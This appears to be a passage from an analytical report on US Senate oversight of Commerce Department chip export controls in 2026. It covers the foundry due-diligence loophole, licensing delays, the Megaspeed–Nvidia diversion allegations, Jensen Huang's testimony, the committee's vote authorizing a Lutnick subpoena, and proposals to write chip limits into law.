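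The disagreement affects whether BIS can penalize companies that sold chips to these subsidiaries without a license. If the requirement never lapsed, as BIS maintained, those sales broke the law. Penalties would still be much harder to impose if BIS had told any of the companies that they didn't need a license. In July Warren asked for every letter or opinion that BIS had sent companies on the question since May 2025. By then she accepted that the May 31 guidance had closed this particular loophole.

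### The foundry loophole

Warren's letter to Kessler of July 17, 2026, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, was mainly about a different gap. It concerned chip foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC. She argued that the gap arose in this way:

1. Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC without revealing that it was the real customer.
2. In January 2025 BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It told foundries to presume that any advanced chip they exported needed a license unless they met certain requirements for checking the order.
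3. The rule did not itself create a license requirement. It relied on the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide.
4. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
5. A foundry could then conclude that it needed no license to ship chips to a customer in, say, Singapore, and so had no reason to make the checks. If that customer was secretly buying for Huawei, the chips could reach China as before.

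Kessler had already given a partial answer on July 14, when he testified that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. Warren replied that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement. Both could be right. Such a sale may well be illegal, but a front company exists to hide who the buyer is, and the checks were meant to make the foundry find out before it shipped anything.

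Kessler gave that testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, not to Warren's committee, so she could follow up only in writing.

She also had some evidence that BIS knew about the problem. On June 17, BIS posted answers to common questions about its May guidance. The answers did not mention foundries, but the file's original name included "fdd," the abbreviation for the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. BIS later changed the name. Politico reported the same month that the department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. Together with that report, the file name makes it plausible that officials had drafted something on foundries and then removed it, though the name alone is weak evidence.

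Warren invoked her right to information under ECRA and set a deadline of August 7. She made six requests, and the law supports some of them better than others:

- License applications, foundries' quarterly reports and their forms for vetting chip designers are information that BIS obtained from companies, which the statute clearly covers.
- Three requests were for letters and opinions that BIS had sent to companies. BIS could argue that it wrote these documents rather than obtaining them.
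- Drafts of the June 17 document, and any internal assessment of whether the foundry rule still worked, are the furthest from the statute's wording. They are also the records most likely to show whether BIS knew about the gap and left it open.

Whatever part Warren's letter played in it, BIS's tightening of the foundry rules in November suggests that the weakness she described was real.

### Staff, licenses and the Entity List

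On July 29 Warren wrote again, this time to both Lutnick and Kessler, to ask whether BIS was still doing its routine work. She gave them two weeks to reply (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Her best evidence was on licensing. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. It processed 30,500 applications, 20 percent fewer than its average for 2019 to 2023. She also cited reports that Kessler was holding up applications while he reviewed large numbers of documents himself, and that some had passed the 90-day limit for resolving them or referring them to the president.

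In 2023 BIS took about 92 days on applications for China and 31 days on all others, and Kendler told the committee that the bureau was deliberately putting careful review ahead of speed. Warren might have welcomed slower decisions in 2025 if the extra time went into checking risky Chinese buyers. But she cited reports of delays to American companies' routine business, which more scrutiny of China would not explain. She asked why the overall average was 62 days, but did not ask for separate averages for China and everywhere else, which would help show whether the extra time went into applications for China.

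Her evidence on staffing was weaker. She wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about 20 percent of its staff and linked this to the delays at BIS, but the figure covers the whole department. She did ask how many people had left BIS itself, how many of those positions it had refilled, and whether it could still meet its legal duties.

The clearest change was in the Entity List. BIS had nearly 600 Chinese companies and other parties on the list in July 2022 and over 800 two years later. According to Warren, BIS had added no one from any country since October 9, 2025, after adding more than 460 entries in each of 2022 and 2023. Yet she also asked why there had been "only" four additions in 2026. She had probably confused additions with the four regulatory notices of all kinds that she said BIS had published that year. Because of this mistake, BIS could easily correct the question instead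 of answering it.

She also cited reports that more than 100 companies flagged as security risks had stayed off the list. In one passage she wrote that BIS had refused to add them, and in another that the administration had blocked BIS from doing so. If Kessler refused, he was the right person for the committee to question, but if the White House overruled him, he could explain what BIS had recommended, though not why the president's advisers rejected it.

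In her July 29 questions, Warren mostly asked for explanations rather than documents, and she did not invoke her ECRA right to information this time. Her request for BIS's 2024 annual report to Congress was easier to judge than the rest because the law already required the bureau to provide it.

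## The Megaspeed inquiry and the attempt to change the law

In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren could set deadlines for BIS but could not enforce them. Five months later, a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company and Nvidia customer, had led the committee to authorize its Republican chair to subpoena a Republican president's Commerce Secretary. No senator audibly objected to the authorization.

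### The allegations about Megaspeed

Citing the New York Times, Warren and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wrote in a letter that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips since June 2024 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They also cited reports that the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and calls itself a "compliant and legal company," according to the Milwaukee Sun.

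Besides diversion, another possible violation depends on who owned Megaspeed. If its parent was Chinese, its purchases needed a license and could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. Warren and Coons described 7Road Holdings as Megaspeed's former parent. Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he said the Chinese government owned. Neither description establishes who owned Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

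The New York Times published an investigation of Megaspeed on October 9, 2025. On October 13, Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who had once held up Alan Estevez's confirmation, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking the department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to US chip companies. Cotton repeated the newspaper's main findings, including near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a Malaysian data center where US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. The chips might have been awaiting shipment to China or installation once the data center was finished.

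BIS had already opened an investigation in 2024, according to CBS News reporting that the Milwaukee Sun carried. Cotton did not mention the investigation. The New York Times reported that the case later moved to the Justice Department, which declined to comment.

Accounts of that move differ. Warren and Coons wrote that the investigation was reportedly "altered" after Nvidia representatives had been in touch with Commerce officials. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), two other senior Democrats cited reports that Commerce had suspended its investigation after hearing from Nvidia. Both could be true if BIS stopped its own work when prosecutors took over. A transfer can also mean that officials take a case seriously, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. But BIS doesn't need a conviction to stop shipments or put a company on the Entity List,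 and handing over the case would not by itself have prevented either.

Whether to add Megaspeed to the Entity List became the main dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had all for months supported listing the company, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). He said on CNBC that the Commerce Department "has the pen." Bragg (2026) reported in *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* that Lutnick had slowed the administration's efforts over the past year, but that President Trump continued to defend him.

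Lutnick's former firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump nominated him. Senators can fairly ask about the holding, though its existence doesn't show that it influenced him.

*Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) reports that the department finally listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026. Bragg's article, from eight days later, does not mention a listing. Readers can check the date in the Federal Register, where BIS publishes additions.

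By then Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told the committee that it had put the company on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. A government listing would still have mattered, because Nvidia's list does not bind other companies that sell servers containing its chips.

The case became a national scandal in late October 2026, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials saw Huang as the target of a Chinese spy operation. They suspected Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him but had a close relationship with him. The security questions for senators were whether she had obtained confidential information about Nvidia and whether officials who knew of the suspicion had kept approving chip sales. A highly classified memo about the relationship had reached Lutnick, according to Lotz and Pantazi.

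### From requests to a summons

On November 11, Warren and Coons told Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and White House Chief of Staff Stephen Miller to preserve their records on Nvidia's exports and the suspected spy operation. They asked for written confirmation by November 17 and a briefing for members of Congress.

The two senators wanted the department to keep several records involving Jeffrey Kessler, including his August 2025 correspondence about Megaspeed with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. They also asked about a reported call between Teter and Kessler about Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive. As a nominee, Kessler had promised the committee aggressive enforcement. These records could show whether he kept that promise when the country's most valuable chip company had an interest in the case.

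A preservation demand is a request to keep records, not to hand them over. Its main use is to make any later loss of records harder to explain.

The next day Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the tax committees of the Senate and House, began a parallel inquiry into sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. The government collects its 25 percent share, they explained, as an import tariff when Nvidia sends the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review. Commerce then licenses the chips for export to China. Wyden and Neal called this an apparent export tax, which the Constitution forbids. They also alleged that some approved Chinese buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses. If so, the problem lies with BIS's vetting of licensed sales as well as with smuggling.

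Warren, Coons, Wyden and Neal were all in the minority. On November 12, Tim Scott, the committee's chair and a member of the majority, asked Huang and Lutnick to testify in public. He cited the committee's authority over export controls and told Huang he was prepared to use subpoenas if Huang refused to come voluntarily. Huang stepped down as chief executive the same day, but Nvidia reinstated him before the hearing. Lutnick agreed to appear on December 10.

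On December 1, John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had pressed BIS about smuggled chips in 2024, told reporters that Lutnick had backed out of testifying. Kennedy said he would vote to subpoena Lutnick, according to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026). The White House had initially told Lutnick not to testify, according to a Semafor report cited in Raw Story's *Lutnick abruptly reverses course and agrees to testify on scandal* (2026).

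Scott responded on X that he was "prepared to compel" Lutnick, would summon Kessler and was demanding that the department keep its records. The wire story *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026) describes what the demand covered:

- records about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer, held by BIS or by Lutnick's own office;
- discussions of whether to put the companies on the Entity List or issue temporary denial orders;
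- any instruction to pause or limit enforcement, or to transfer it to the Justice Department;
- officials' communications with the companies' executives, lawyers and lobbyists, including text messages and messages on encrypted apps;
- the notices BIS had sent since January 2025 to tell individual companies that they needed a license.

Scott's demand was in some ways better aimed than the Democrats' letter. It directly addressed who had delayed action on Megaspeed, and it covered the private messaging apps that officials might use to avoid leaving a record.

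According to the same wire story, Scott summoned Kessler to a public hearing on December 10 in Lutnick's place. The Senate Banking Committee had not publicly confirmed that date as of December 3. Scott's post on X gave no date, and the committee's *Hearings* page listed no session with either Kessler or Lutnick. Senate rules normally require a week's public notice of a hearing, though a committee can shorten that for good cause.

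Lutnick changed his position again within hours. Late on December 1 a White House official said Lutnick would agree to a rescheduled hearing. The next day the Washington Post reported that he would testify only in private, according to Political Wire's *Lutnick Will Testify to Senators in Private Hearing* (2026). On December 3 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would "voluntarily testify at a public hearing" on December 17.

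Senators can go into more detail in a private interview, but the public cannot compare the answers with what Lutnick does afterward. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for an even larger public hearing, in which the Banking and Commerce committees would question him together (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026).

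### What Huang told the committee

Huang was the only witness on December 3. Two days earlier, he had answered questions from House investigators behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Warren opened by saying the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him, rather than the affair itself.

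Huang made his most important concession in reply to Scott: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Nvidia had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed.

Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican, asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang answered that during inspections of Megaspeed's data centers, the company seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Cotton had instead written in his letter that Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling.

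In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. He said he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information, did not believe she was a spy, and never received a defensive briefing about her from the government.

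The first two denials are about belief, which makes them hard to disprove. They are also narrower than the law, because the export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a company's willful avoidance of facts. Huang knew of the investigation in 2024, and Nvidia did not stop selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. The committee would need to know how many chips Nvidia sold the company in between and what its compliance staff had written about the customer by then. Senators would learn more from those documents than from more questions about what Huang believed.

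Warren accused Huang of having lied when he said there was no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," he replied, again citing his belief about Megaspeed. She then asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also said that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to keep or hand over records.

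The day before, EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) had reported that Nvidia received subpoenas in criminal smuggling cases as a witness, not as the focus. Prosecutors can subpoena a company without questioning its chief executive, so Huang's answer may have been accurate. Still, it is surprising that nobody had questioned him about a customer that bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

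Nvidia responded to the broader criticism by promising better compliance. Huang said the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia had also deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology meant to help detect smuggled chips. Williams and Cirrone (2026) reported in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation* that Scott nevertheless ordered the company and its board to preserve their records.

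The White House mostly defended the people involved. Its top economic adviser defended Trump's intervention on Huang's behalf after Huang resigned (Viviani, 2026, *White House defends Trump's Nvidia intervention*). Huang testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Warren said at the hearing that Trump had claimed to have confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. That assurance was premature at best if the Justice Department is still investigating.

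### Draft rules and the subpoena vote

The day after Teter testified privately, Andy Kim, the New Jersey Democrat, alleged that Teter had said the Commerce Department gave him direct access to shape export control rules before it issued them. Kim also said that Teter had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

This is one senator's summary of closed-door testimony, and the exact wording matters. Agencies often consult companies about technical rules, and Pat Toomey had wanted Estevez to promise that BIS would do so. But ECRA lets BIS skip public comment, so a company with early access could influence a rule that its critics had no chance to see. Sharing a draft with Chinese companies would be worse, because it could give the rule's targets time to buy chips or reorganize before the rule took effect. The committee could check Kim's account by comparing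 the drafts Nvidia received with the final rules and asking which officials sent the drafts.

When the questioning ended, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, moved to authorize a subpoena for Lutnick. Tillis said Lutnick's earlier refusal had "cost him two more holds" on Commerce nominees. The committee approved the motion by voice vote, so Scott can issue a subpoena without another vote if Lutnick does not appear on December 17.

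Lutnick had already agreed to testify when the committee voted, so the subpoena itself did not change his mind. Lotz and Pantazi credit his agreement to repeated negotiations with Scott, subpoena threats and White House involvement. The vote did mean that if Lutnick backed out again on December 17, Scott could subpoena him without reassembling the committee just before the holidays. Scott and Warren also said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board.

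### Writing chip limits into law

The AI OVERWATCH Act (S.4456) would put limits on AI chip exports into law, and the Senate's annual defense bill contains an 18-month version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House bill of the same name in January 2026. The House bill would require BIS to show proposed licenses for advanced chips going to China to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Congress would then have 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, much as it can with large arms sales.

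A review period would inform the committee before a sale, while it could still act. Warren had to invoke ECRA to learn about the first H200 approval after the fact. But the president can veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one. A fixed limit is stronger because BIS could not license a chip above it, even if the president wanted the sale.

Supporters of a fixed limit can point out that the administration used its discretion to trade away the H20 restrictions and suspend the rule on listed companies' subsidiaries in deals with Beijing. A statute would prevent the administration from bargaining away such controls unless Congress agreed.

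Opponents can reply that chips improve faster than Congress legislates. A limit that blocks powerful chips today might block ordinary ones in three years, and manufacturers could design products to fall just below it. Some also argue that the US is safer if other countries depend on American chips. Huang told the committee that the world's AI infrastructure should be "built on American technology," but also that Americans should get the most advanced chips first.

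The 18-month version partly addresses the objection about outdated limits, since Congress would soon have to look at the numbers again. But a company or a foreign buyer might wait for the limits to expire.

A license review or a limit on sales to China might not have stopped Megaspeed. If it hid its owners or the chips' destination, its purchases would have looked like those of a Singaporean company, and Congress would have had no license to review. Chris McGuire, a China and technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said "the real scandal here is the lack of enforcement." Inspectors, and officials willing to act on their findings, matter more in a case like this than a tighter limit on chips.

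The committee had done little in public to build a case for new legislation. Its hearings page lists none with "export controls" in the title between September 2025 and Huang's appearance, although the committee held a hearing on AI and the American dream in June 2026. If Congress does not pass S.4456 before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026) reported that Warren is expected to chair the committee. As chair, she would decide whether the committee votes on a new version.
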